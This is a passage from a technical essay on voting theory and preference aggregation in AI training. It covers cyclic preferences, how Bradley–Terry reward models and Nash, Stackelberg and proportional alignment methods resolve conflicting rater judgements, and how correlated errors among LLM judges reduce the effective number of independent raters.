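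There is one case where isolated comparisons do reveal inconsistency. Every transitive ranking agrees with either one or two of the preferences A over B, B over C and C over A. If all raters are consistent, the shares of raters with these three preferences must therefore add up to a number between 1 and 2:

$$1 \le p_{AB} + p_{BC} + p_{CA} \le 2.$$

Shares of 80% on each of the three pairs add up to 2.4. A cyclic rater contributes 3 to this sum and a consistent one at most 2, so at least 40% of the raters must have given cyclic answers. This assumes that the groups judging different pairs are alike, as they should be if the researcher assigns raters at random. In the original example the total is exactly 2, so we can't conclude that any rater was cyclic.

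Sampling noise can also produce cycles. If a population is evenly divided on all three pairs and a separate, odd-sized group judges each pair, majorities form a cycle 25% of the time. If everyone instead submits a random ranking, the rate is at most 8.8%. Splitting the pairs among different raters therefore makes accidental cycles about three times as common in large groups. Larger samples don't prevent these accidents when opinion is evenly divided, but they show how small the true margins are. Two-to-one results from three raters per pair mean very little, whereas an evenly divided population would almost never produce 200 to 100 on all three pairs. Resampling the data, as Barbaro and Kurella did, can also show whether a cycle is fragile.

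### Is a cyclic model noisy, or does it have several rankings?

A single model can also be inconsistent in more than one way. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations represented seven moral principles and came in six sets of different severity. Each pair was shown in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model rather than estimating it from repeated questions.

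In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable answers fitted a single ranking of the principles. Coin tosses on all 21 pairs would do this only 0.24% of the time. But the preferences were often weak, and only 8 sets had a probability of at least 90% for the preferred answer on every pair. A mixture of consistent rankings could produce the probabilities in only 13 sets, so in most of the other 47 the model was not simply switching between several coherent moral outlooks. The models had to answer without first reasoning in text, which may have affected the results.

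Averaging made the models look much more orderly. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted a single ranking and passed the mixture test. Gemini passed that test after averaging, although none of its individual sets had. Wasson and colleagues call this an artefact. That seems right for averages over different levels of severity, because those are different questions, but averaging over the two orders is also a standard way to remove the effect of order. The result is the reverse of Condorcet's paradox, in which consistent individuals produce a cyclic group.

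*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) is more favourable to the idea that a model has several rankings. Seven models compared every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks, repeatedly and with different wordings. Two tasks were factual, such as judging which city has more people. In the other two, the models judged which joke is funnier and which person a runaway car should sacrifice.

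Chawla and colleagues first tested a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. If a rater has one score for each option and adds the same kind of random noise to every score, then whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C at least as often as the more frequent of those two results. Preferences of 70% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 60% for A over C violate this condition without forming a cycle. The researchers found violations too large for such noise to explain in nearly all combinations of model and task. These violations remained when they held the wording and order fixed.

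Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of several Bradley–Terry models often predicted new choices better than a single one. On the runaway car, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was 2.57 for human respondents. This conflicts with Wasson and colleagues' finding less than it seems to, because their test requires a mixture to reproduce every probability, and a mixture can predict choices better than a single ranking without doing that.

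Chawla and colleagues suggest that the separate rankings reflect different values in the text and feedback from which the models learned. This is plausible for moral dilemmas, but one model, OLMo 3 7B, had 4.86 effective rankings for city populations, where there is only one correct answer. Patchy knowledge or inconsistent rules of thumb may explain that result better than different values. In tests on artificial data, the method was also less accurate with five rankings than with four or fewer.

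Repeated questions are less informative about a model than about a person. A person can compare all three pairs in one sitting, which shows whether the answers fit together. A model usually makes each comparison without access to its other answers, so even a model that switches between consistent rankings could use a different ranking for each pair and produce a cycle. A researcher could ask for all three judgements in one conversation, but the model's earlier answers might then influence the later ones.

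## What does preference training do with conflicting judgements?

Developers also use pairwise judgements to train language models. In the standard method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters see a prompt with two responses and choose the better one. The developers then fit a *reward model*, which gives each response a numerical score, and train the language model to produce responses with high scores. One score per response cannot represent a cycle, so the reward model turns any set of judgements into a ranking. Fitting a reward model is therefore a voting method, although designers usually think of it as statistical estimation.

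### The Bradley–Terry loss and the Borda count

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model. If response X has the score $r_X$, the chance that a rater prefers X to Y is

$$\sigma(r_X - r_Y), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Let $p_{XY}$ be the share of raters who prefer X to Y, and $w_{XY}$ the share of comparisons that concern this pair. With plenty of data, the best scores minimize the loss

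$$L(r) = -\sum_{X \neq Y} w_{XY}\, p_{XY} \log \sigma(r_X - r_Y).$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to every score is zero:

$$\sum_{Y \neq X} w_{XY}\big(\sigma(r_X - r_Y) - p_{XY}\big) = 0.$$

The fitted model may therefore be wrong about every single pair, as long as it predicts each response's total number of wins correctly. If all pairs are equally common, the weights cancel, and with $N$ raters

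$$\sum_{Y \neq X} \sigma(r_X - r_Y) = \sum_{Y \neq X} p_{XY} = \frac{b(X)}{N}.$$

If we add $\sigma(0) = 1/2$ for X against itself, the left side becomes $f(r_X)$, where $f(t) = \sum_Z \sigma(t - r_Z)$ is the same function for every response. Since $f$ increases with $t$, a response with a higher Borda score always has a higher fitted score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's work on tournaments. Early versions assumed that the choices followed the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption that cyclic preferences violate. They credit Anderson and colleagues (2009) with a result close to the general one and Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) with restating it for RLHF.

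In Profile Two (four ABC, three BCA, two CAB), the Borda scores are 10, 10 and 7. The fitted scores of A and B are equal, and C's is lower by $\ln(11/7) \approx 0.45$. The model predicts an even split between A and B, although 67% of the raters prefer A. It also predicts that 61% prefer A to C, but only 44% do.

A larger reward model would not fix this. To match all three majorities, the score differences would have to be $\ln 2$ for A over B, $\ln 3.5$ for B over C and $\ln 1.25$ for C over A. These add up to about 2.17, but score differences around a loop always add up to zero. A more detailed description of the responses can expose more cycles, and Dong and colleagues weigh this drawback against the information lost in a coarser description. They also show that training the description and the scores together is not guaranteed to find the best balance. The same trade-off applies to *direct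 preference optimization* (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

### The winner depends on which pairs people compare

The Borda result holds only if all pairs are equally common in the data. The next table uses the same nine raters as Profile Two and changes only how often each pair appears.

| Comparisons in the data | A's lead over B | A's lead over C | Order |
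|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally often | 0 | 0.45 | A and B tie, then C |
| A–B twice as often as the others | 0.27 | 0.59 | ABC |
| B–C twice as often | −0.14 | 0.60 | BAC |
| C–A twice as often | −0.13 | 0.18 | BAC |
| No C–A comparisons | 0.69 | 1.95 | ABC |
| No A–B comparisons | −1.48 | −0.22 | BCA |
| No B–C comparisons | 0.69 | −0.22 | CAB |

Oversampling A–B puts A first because A wins that comparison by two to one. Oversampling B–C gives more weight to B's large win over C. If one pair is missing from the data, any of the three options can come first. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) makes the same point about a cycle of three.

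Raters often compare whatever responses a language model has written, so the model's output determines how common each pair is. If the model writes A and B twice as often as C, raters will compare A with B twice as often as they compare either one with C. Halpern and colleagues explain that, in this setting, the scores rank responses by their chance of beating a response drawn at random from the same model.

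Paraphrases can therefore also change which response comes first. In Profile Two, B comes first if the model writes a second version of C that raters judge exactly as they judge C, while a second version of B puts A first. Halpern and colleagues describe a method from Procaccia and colleagues that reduces this problem by giving less weight to a response with many close neighbours. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a near-copy then barely changes the scores if preferences vary smoothly between similar responses, but somebody still has to decide how to measure similarity.

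Small differences in score can have large effects once training begins. Developers usually reward high scores but penalize the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. If $\pi_0(X)$ is the original probability of response X, the ideal result of this training is

$$\pi(X) \propto \pi_0(X)\, e^{\beta r_X},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Suppose that $\beta$ is 10 and the original model writes A, B and C equally often. With equal sampling, the trained model answers A and B about half the time each. Doubling the A–B comparisons makes it answer A 94% of the time, and doubling the B–C comparisons makes it answer B 80% of the time.

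Data processing that appears only to remove noise can also change the voting method. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers collect several judgements on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. The reward model then follows the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by how many pairwise contests they win. In Profile One (three ABC, two BAC, two BCA, two CAB), this changes the top option from B, the Borda winner, to A, the Condorcet winner. In Profile Two, each option wins one contest, so all three tie.

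### Reversal pairs and triplets in training data

With equal sampling, the order of the fitted scores satisfies both the neutral reversal requirement (NRR) and the neutral Condorcet requirement (NCR), because the Borda order does. The gaps between the scores still change. Adding one triplet to Profile Two reduces C's gap from 0.45 to 0.34, so later training moves the language model less.

Uneven sampling can stop a triplet from cancelling, but not a reversal pair. Adding a reversal pair moves every $p_{XY}$ towards one half by the same proportion. Each response's win rate against a random opponent moves in the same way, so the order stays the same however often the model writes each response. A triplet cancels only if each response is compared equally often with each of the other two. Suppose the only raters are ABC, BCA and CAB, but the A–B pair appears twice as often as the others. A then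 comes first, C second and B last, which violates neutrality because the raters' rankings are symmetric.

Preference training averages cycles away, but only partly and by accident. Saari argued for cancelling triplets because he thought they were ties. Developers who minimize a Bradley–Terry loss may never have considered whether triplets are ties, and their method doesn't cancel them consistently.

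### One judgement per comparison

Dong and colleagues report a more favourable result by Xiao and colleagues (2025), who found that if a single evaluator labels each comparison, RLHF always respects pairwise majorities and picks the Condorcet winner when there is one. This is consistent with the Borda result if each pair has only one label, because every $p_{XY}$ is then 1 or 0 and all margins are the same size. An option that wins all its comparisons then has the highest possible Borda score, and if the labels form a ranking, the Borda order matches it.

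However, each majority in these data consists of one person. Suppose we draw one of the nine raters at random to label each pair in Profile One, with a separate draw for each pair. A beats both rivals in the labels only if the raters drawn for A–B and A–C both prefer A, which has a probability of $5/9 \times 5/9$, or 31%. For B, the probability is $4/9 \times 7/9$, or 35%. The labels are more likely to make B the Condorcet winner than A, although A is the Condorcet winner among all nine raters. A reward model also learns from many similar prompts at once. To the extent that it treats them alike, it pools their labels, and the sizes of the majorities matter again.

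### Unanimous preferences that the reward model reverses

So far, each response has had its own freely chosen score. A real reward model must also score responses that nobody has judged, so it calculates scores from features of the text. Scores calculated this way can violate *Pareto optimality*, meaning that the model can rank Y above X even when every rater prefers X to Y. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Ge and colleagues (2024) that shows this for *linear* reward models, which represent each response by a list of numbers and score it by a weighted sum. The theorem holds even with complete data and covers a wide range of convex losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss.

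*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure with an example of one rater and three responses, to which numbers have been added here. Each response has two features: X is (1, 0), Y is (0, 0) and Z is (−0.01, 0.01). The rater gives the first feature a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1, and so slightly prefers Z to Y. Suppose the squares of the reward model's weights must add up to 1. X differs from the other two almost entirely in the first feature, and these comparisons dominate the loss, so the best weights are close to (1, 0). Z then scores about −0.01 and Y scores 0, which reverses the only rater's preference. When several raters disagree, the limit on the weights is unnecessary, because large weights add too much to the loss on the disputed comparisons, which has the same effect.

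Hollender and Kraiczy apply this to training with written principles, where each principle acts as a rater. A response could be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still get a higher reward. They prove that the problem persists with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, within suitable limits on the size of the network's parameters. Three raters are enough to cause the problem, and for polynomials of degree two, eight responses are also enough.

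In all these constructions, the reversed preference is between two nearly identical responses, so the mistake could be harmless. The theorems show that a unanimous preference can be overruled, but they don't show that this often happens to preferences that matter.

Hollender and Kraiczy also find that training does respect unanimity when the reward is linear, at least two raters differ, and the feature differences in the data all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. Covering every direction equally is not enough if the lengths differ. Developers could rescale the lengths, but to cover all directions evenly they would have to reweight the comparisons or collect new ones.

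Ge and colleagues also considered *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires the reward model to return the ranking formed by the pairwise majorities whenever they form one. Linear reward models can violate this too, which is less surprising because even free scores put B above A in Profile One. Dong and colleagues credit Hollender and Kraiczy with restoring both conditions, but Hollender and Kraiczy prove that majority consistency still fails in the ideal case. They argue that this may be acceptable. If two groups of raters want the reward to point in different directions, majority consistency makes the result jump from one direction to the other as a group's share passes 50%, when an intermediate direction may be better. This argument resembles Borda's side of the old dispute.

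### Nash learning

*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids scores. It starts from a *preference model*, which predicts the share of raters who prefer one response to another, and so can represent a cycle. If $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that raters prefer a response from language model $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

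For a single prompt with a fixed set of responses, the solution is the maximal lottery, which for Profile Two gives A a probability of 5/9, B 1/9 and C 3/9. In practice, a model approaches such a solution by competing against versions of itself, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

Oversampling a pair does not change the target, provided the preference model predicts every pair correctly. Exact copies of a response do not change it either, though Halpern and colleagues warn that slightly different copies can. If raters have not compared two responses, the preference model's prediction for that pair is still a guess.

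Gölz and colleagues proved bounds on how well different methods satisfy raters. They assume that each rater's satisfaction with a response lies between 0 and 1, and that the rater prefers X to Y with probability $\sigma(\eta \cdot \text{difference in satisfaction})$, so a larger $\eta$ means more reliable choices. A method's *distortion* is the highest achievable average satisfaction divided by the average satisfaction the method achieves, in the worst case consistent with the comparisons. For large $\eta$, Nash learning has a distortion of at most about $\eta/2$, and no method that uses the same anonymous comparisons can guarantee less. The Borda winner's distortion can be at least about $\eta$, and the best known upper bound grows with $\eta^2$. The penalty for moving away from the original model doesn't weaken the Nash guarantee if the comparison is with other models that move no further.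 These are worst-case bounds, so they don't show how much the methods differ on ordinary prompts.

Pásztor and colleagues tested an implementation of Nash learning on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. A preference model fitted to human ratings ranked the trained model's responses above the original model's 72% of the time, and above those of a standard RLHF method 61% of the time. Nash learning optimizes against this kind of preference model, so human judges could have given different results.

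### Stackelberg learning

Pásztor and colleagues propose a game with turns instead. A *Leader* gives a response, and a *Follower* sees it and tries to give one that raters would prefer. The Leader chooses its response knowing that the Follower will do this. Without penalties for moving away from the original model, the Leader's problem is

$$\max_X \min_Y \; p_{XY}.$$

This is the minimax method from elections, so in Profile Two the Leader answers A. The Follower replies with C, which beats A.

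Pásztor and colleagues prove that the game always has a deterministic solution when there are no penalties, and exactly one solution when both players face a penalty. For the training algorithm, they show only that the average of its successive models converges, not that the last model does.

In tests, the Leader did about as well as Nash learning. The judging model chose the Follower's responses over the original model's 80% of the time, over Nash learning's 59% of the time, and over the Leader's 60.5% of the time. The Follower gets a second attempt, but that alone doesn't explain the gain. When the Nash-trained model was asked to improve its own response, the judging model chose the new version only 49% of the time.

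With a larger, 8-billion-parameter model, the Follower, which writes the second response, scored 44.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of which answers judges prefer. The Leader scored 35.0%, and a DPO-trained model with the same starting point scored 33.4%. But the Follower complied with only 62% of the prompts in a test of precise instructions, compared with 72% for the Leader and 75% for the DPO model.

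### Population-proportional alignment

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, have a different aim. They want each response to appear roughly as often as raters rank it first. Pairwise comparisons don't reveal first choices, but they do limit them. If only 4/9 of the raters prefer A to C, then at most 4/9 can rank A first. For each response, Kim and colleagues take the lowest such limit and make the probabilities proportional to it:

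$$u_X = \min_{Y \neq X} p_{XY}, \qquad \pi(X) = \frac{u_X}{\sum_Z u_Z}.$$

The method turns the numbers $u_X$, which the Stackelberg Leader also compares, into probabilities. In Profile Two they are 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9, which happen to equal the shares of first choices. In Profile One they are 5/9, 4/9 and 2/9, which gives probabilities of 5/11, 4/11 and 2/11. Raters in Profile One rank B first more often than A, by four to three, but the method gives A the higher probability because the comparisons don't show how often each option is ranked first.

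The method guarantees each response a probability of at least $1/\sum_Z u_Z$ times its share of first choices. This factor is 9/11 in Profile One. A group that makes up a share $w$ of the raters cannot push its favourite above a probability of $(1 + w)/2$ by misreporting its preferences. Proportionality conflicts with Condorcet's principle, since always choosing the Condorcet winner gives every other response a probability of zero. An adjustable version of the method moves gradually towards the minimax winner.

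Kim and colleagues tested this on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Films picked by RLHF or Nash learning beat a randomly chosen film about 77% of the time, but both methods gave some people's favourites no chance of being picked. The proportional method's picks won only 60% of the time, but every film got at least 49% of its proportional share. The results were weaker for language models. With simulated preferences about the style of answers, the proportional method's smallest ratio of probability to share was 0.50, compared with 0.38 for DPO, at almost the same win rate. With preferences about the level of expertise, the ratios were 0.14 and 0.13.

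### Losses that imitate other voting methods

A developer who wants a single score for each response but not the Borda order could change the loss. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, propose losses that are meant to imitate the Copeland and Kemeny rules. The simpler one replaces the logarithmic penalty with an S-shaped curve. If a rater prefers X to Y, the penalty is

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{r_Y - r_X}{\tau}\right).$$

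When $\tau$ is small, this is nearly 0 if the scores agree with the rater and nearly 1 if they don't. With equal sampling, the total counts disagreements, as the Kemeny rule does, so the best scores for Profile Two rank the options ABC. But the curve is almost flat where the scores are badly wrong, so training does little to correct them.

The argument for the Copeland loss is less convincing. An and colleagues prove that, for any one pair, it gives the higher score to the option that the majority prefers. Their analysis shows that the Bradley–Terry loss does this too, so the theorem doesn't establish that the loss follows Copeland rather than Borda. The two rules differ only when scores have to fit several pairs at once. The Copeland loss also weights each pair in proportion to its margin, whereas the Copeland rule ignores the size of a win. If the curve is sharp and the extra penalty on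 large score differences is very small, minimizing the total loss in Profile Two again gives ABC, the Kemeny ranking, instead of Copeland's three-way tie. An and colleagues report experiments only on synthetic data.

### How the alternatives treat the two requirements

The next table assumes accurate data on every pair and no penalty for moving away from the original language model.

| Method | Profile Two | NRR | NCR |
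|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, equal sampling | A and B tie | Yes | Yes |
| Bradley–Terry, uneven sampling | A, B or C first, depending on the data | Yes | No |
| Bradley–Terry on majority labels | A, B and C tie | Yes | No |
| Nash learning | A 5/9, B 1/9, C 3/9 | Yes | No |
| Stackelberg Leader | A | Yes | No |
| Kemeny-like loss | ABC | Yes | No |
| Proportional method | A 4/9, B 3/9, C 2/9 | No | No |

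The proportional method violates both requirements by design. If two raters with the rankings ABC and CBA join Profile Two, the method's probabilities change to 5/12, 4/12 and 3/12. The two raters disagree about every pair, but each still counts towards how often the language model should give their favourite response. Cancelling opposite judgements makes sense when a group has to reach one decision, but much less sense when the group can divide the outcome between its members.

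### One response or a random mix

An election picks one winner, but a language model can answer the same prompt thousands of times and vary its response. Kim and colleagues imagine two groups of raters, almost equal in size, who want different responses. RLHF and Nash learning both always give the slightly larger group's response, so a tiny change in the groups' sizes can reverse the result. Giving each response some of the time avoids this sudden reversal and lets both views appear.

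But a random mix doesn't match responses to the people who want them. If a randomly chosen rater from Profile Two uses a language model that always answers A, the chance of getting their first choice is 4/9, or 44%. With the proportional mix, it is

$$\left(\tfrac{4}{9}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{3}{9}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{2}{9}\right)^2 = \tfrac{29}{81},$$

or 36%, and the Nash mix gives the same figure. The average satisfaction from a mix also can't exceed that from the best single response, because it is a weighted average of what the responses in the mix achieve. Someone who cares about average satisfaction should therefore mix only if they don't know which response is best. Gölz and colleagues' guarantee is valuable for this reason, since comparisons leave the strength of preferences unknown.

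A mix is more useful when people can ask for another response. Pásztor and colleagues consider a user who holds one of the rankings in an evenly divided triplet. Independent draws from the Nash mix include the user's favourite 56% of the time after two attempts and 70% after three. The Stackelberg Follower, which moves around the cycle, includes it 67% of the time after two attempts and 100% after three. Showing the user two or three different responses side by side would do as well, even without a cycle, but someone would first have to find responses that differ in ways that matter to users.

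A proportional mix has little merit for questions of fact. If 70% of raters prefer the correct dose of a drug and 30% prefer a wrong one, the proportional method gives the wrong dose 30% of the time. RLHF and Nash learning, without the penalty for moving away from the original model, would always give the correct one.

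## When is it wrong to treat raters as interchangeable?

Under the neutral reversal requirement (NRR), an ABC ranking cancels a CBA ranking no matter who gave either of them. Under the neutral Condorcet requirement (NCR), an ABC, a BCA and a CAB ranking cancel even if one comes from an expert and the other two from beginners. Both requirements make sense only if all these raters deserve equal weight.

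### Raters of unequal accuracy

Suppose two doctors disagree about which of two drugs cures more patients. The doctor who favours A gets such questions right 80% of the time, the doctor who favours B gets them right 60% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. If the drugs seemed equally promising beforehand, the odds that A is better are

$$\frac{0.8/0.2}{0.6/0.4} = \frac{4}{1.5} \approx 2.7,$$

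which is a probability of 73%. With more raters it is easier to add than to multiply, so each rater's weight is the logarithm of their odds of being right:

$$w_i = \ln \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

The two doctors have weights of 1.39 and 0.41, so their votes don't cancel. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush with a 1982 proof that no other way of combining independent answers to a two-option question is right more often than this weighted vote. The weighted total is the logarithm of how many times more probable the votes are if A is correct than if B is, so the option it favors is always the more probable answer. A rater who is right only 30% of the time gets a weight of −0.85, so their vote counts for the option they rejected. Dietrich, in *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures*, derives similar weights without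 assuming prior probabilities, and lets raters submit degrees of belief instead of votes.

The same weights work for rankings in Condorcet's model, where a given rater has the same chance of ordering any pair correctly. The most likely ranking is the one with the largest weighted number of pairwise agreements with the raters, which is a weighted Kemeny rule. If the first doctor ranks three drugs ABC and the second ranks them CBA, this reversal pair is $(4/1.5)^3 \approx 19$ times as probable if ABC is correct as if CBA is, and applying NRR would discard that evidence.

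Weighting raters by accuracy can also remove the cycle from a triplet. If the ABC rater is right 80% of the time and the BCA and CAB raters are right 60% of the time, log-odds weights give margins of 1.39 for A over B, 1.39 for B over C and 0.58 for A over C, so A beats both B and C. With these weights, one 80% rater outweighs three 60% raters but not four.

Equal weights can make a group less accurate than its best member. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) discusses a group of five in which two members get a weight of one third each and the other three get one ninth each. If the two are experts who are each right 90% of the time and the others are each right 60% of the time, simple majority voting is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either expert alone. The weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time, because the experts decide the outcome when they agree and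 the other three decide it when they don't. The exact log-odds weights would give the same decisions, so rough weights are sometimes good enough.

Log-odds weights still require an estimate of each rater's accuracy. A rater who gets all ten test questions right has an estimated weight of infinity, which is absurd. For cases with few test questions, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, the share of correct answers minus one half. This gives our two doctors weights of 0.3 and 0.1, close to the right proportion. But it gives a rater with 99% accuracy less than five times the weight of one with 60% accuracy, when the correct ratio is above eleven.

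### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Often there are no test questions with known answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate accuracy anyway. They had medical records in mind, where several people record facts about a patient and nobody knows the true value. Their method gives each rater a table of error rates, with the chance of each response for each possible true answer. It then alternates between two steps:

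1. Using the current error rates, estimate how probable each answer to each question is.
2. Using those probabilities as a provisional answer key, estimate each rater's error rates again.

The steps repeat until the estimates settle. The majority's answers can serve as the first provisional key.

It may seem surprising that this works at all, but agreement between raters contains information about their accuracy. Two independent raters agree on a two-option question when both are right or both are wrong, so

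$$2 \times \text{(share of agreements)} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1).$$

Suppose the first of three raters agrees with each of the others on 56% of questions, while the other two agree with each other on 52%. The products are 0.12, 0.12 and 0.04. For the first rater, $(2p_1 - 1)^2 = 0.12 \times 0.12 / 0.04 = 0.36$, which gives an accuracy of 80%. The same calculation gives 60% for the other two. Accuracies of 20%, 40% and 40% would fit equally well, so we have to assume the raters are mostly better than chance. With only 100 questions, chance moves each agreement rate by about five points, more than the four-point difference between them, so the method needs a lot of data.

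The calculation also requires the raters to make mistakes independently. If the two 60% raters are copies of one program, they agree with each other on every question and with the best rater on 56% of questions. The calculation then gives an accuracy of 100% for the copies and 56% for the best rater. These estimates are badly wrong, even though they fit the data perfectly.

Similar methods exist for pairwise preferences. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) gives each judge $k$ its own sensitivity $\gamma_k$ in the Bradley–Terry model:

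$$P(k \text{ prefers } X \text{ to } Y) = \sigma\big(\gamma_k (s_X - s_Y)\big).$$

A judge with $\gamma_k$ near zero chooses almost at random and has little influence on the scores. The ordinary model is anonymous because it sets every $\gamma_k$ to 1. *Who can we trust?* (2026) adds a similar parameter for each judge, or for each judge and each aspect of quality, and tests the resulting rankings against human scores.

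### Raters who share their mistakes

Two raters can be equally accurate and still not deserve a full vote each. If $n$ raters have errors with the same variance $v$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between each two of them, the variance of their average error is $\frac{v}{n}\big(1 + (n-1)\rho\big)$. Independent raters would have $v/n$. The group therefore contains as much information, in this sense, as

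$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent raters. Five judges with a correlation of 0.6 are worth $5/3.4 \approx 1.5$. Adding more judges of the same kind can never raise the number above $1/0.6 \approx 1.7$.

This number describes the variance of an average, so it doesn't directly measure how often a majority vote will be right. Suppose five judges are each right 80% of the time. On 60% of questions, chosen at random, they all give the same answer, and on the rest they judge independently, so their correlation is 0.6. Their majority is right 86% of the time, whereas five independent judges would reach 94%.

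Exact copies are the extreme case. If three models return the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, the result is a tie. Running the first model three times instead of once makes three of the five rankings ABC, an absolute majority, without adding any new opinion. Copies also distort the result when opposed rankings are cancelled. If three copies of one model return ABC and two unrelated judges return CBA, cancelling two opposed pairs leaves a single ABC ranking, so A wins even though two of the three sources prefer C. Giving each copy a third of a vote solves both problems, but this requires knowing which raters are copies.

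### How correlated are language models?

Real models are rarely exact copies, but they share training data and methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. For 349 models on another leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. A greater concern for users of panels is that accurate models agreed on mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies. According to Kim and colleagues, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*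 (2025) found the same trend with a different measure of similarity.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had answered each question, and their majority answer counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The models' majority answer was right on 72% of questions, compared with 94% for simulated independent judges with the same error rates. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

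Kohli estimates that human panels are about twice as independent. That comparison probably overstates people's independence, because it draws each human answer separately from the pooled answers to a question, and so would not detect whether the same few people tended to make the same mistakes throughout.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) also tested newer models on pairs of responses where one was known to be better. All judges in this comparison saw the same 400 pairs.

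| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

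The three models from different companies shared more of their errors than the three from Google did, so choosing judges from several providers does not guarantee independence. Maximizing the number of effective judges is not enough either. In the table, the mixed panel had nearly three times as many effective judges as the GPT, Claude and Grok panel, but its majority was slightly less accurate. On a second dataset about safety, where the frontier models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did best.

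Shared errors also distort statistical tests. Hossain and colleagues treated the ten open models' 1,000 votes on each sample of 100 response pairs as separate observations. This produced a significant difference in up to 28% of the samples that disappeared when each pair counted as one observation.

Weighting raters differently has not reliably recovered the lost information. Kohli's accuracy-based weights raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%, while the Dawid–Skene method lowered it to 70.7%. Weights based on the correlations themselves helped on one dataset and did worse than plain voting on another. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, the best single model on 91%, and at least one model on 98%. The paper concludes that the group knows the answers but that no unsupervised voting rule can recover them.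 Neither conclusion follows. Fifteen models guessing at random between four answers would include the right one 99% of the time, and a test of majority voting doesn't show that every other unsupervised rule would fail.

### A pool that doesn't match the population

Raters usually stand in for a larger population, such as the users of a product. Even if every rater is independent and competent, the pool may contain too many people from one group. The standard remedy is to weight each rater by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool.

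Suppose the two CAB raters in Profile One (three ABC, two BAC, two BCA, two CAB) are the only ones from a region where a third of all users live. They make up two ninths of the pool, so each gets a weight of 1.5, and each of the other seven gets 6/7.

| | Equal weights | Weights by region |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 2.1 |
| B over C | 5 | 3 |
| C over A | −1 | 0.4 |
| Borda scores of A, B and C | 10, 11, 6 | 9.9, 9.4, 7.7 |
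| Kemeny ranking | ABC | ABC |

This modest correction removes the Condorcet winner, creates a cycle and changes the Borda winner from B to A. Whether the profile contains a cycle therefore depends on who was in the pool. One weakness of the correction is that two people now represent the views of a third of the population.

Weighting raters by region breaks anonymity between raters, but unlike weighting by accuracy, it keeps the idea that people count equally, since its purpose is to treat the people behind the raters alike. Splitting one vote between copies of a program has a similar justification.

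*Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate maximal lottery for each context instead of one for everybody, because preferences vary between groups of users as well as between tasks and languages. People in any one context compare only some of the options, so the method corrects for this by estimating how likely each set of options was to appear in the data. The correction assumes that, within a context, whether a comparison appears is unrelated to its result. This would be false if dissatisfied users were more likely to leave a rating.

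Most corrections also need to know which group each rater belongs to. Kim and colleagues' method for population-proportional alignment needs only the comparisons, but it makes the results proportional to opinions in the pool, so it reproduces any imbalance the pool has.

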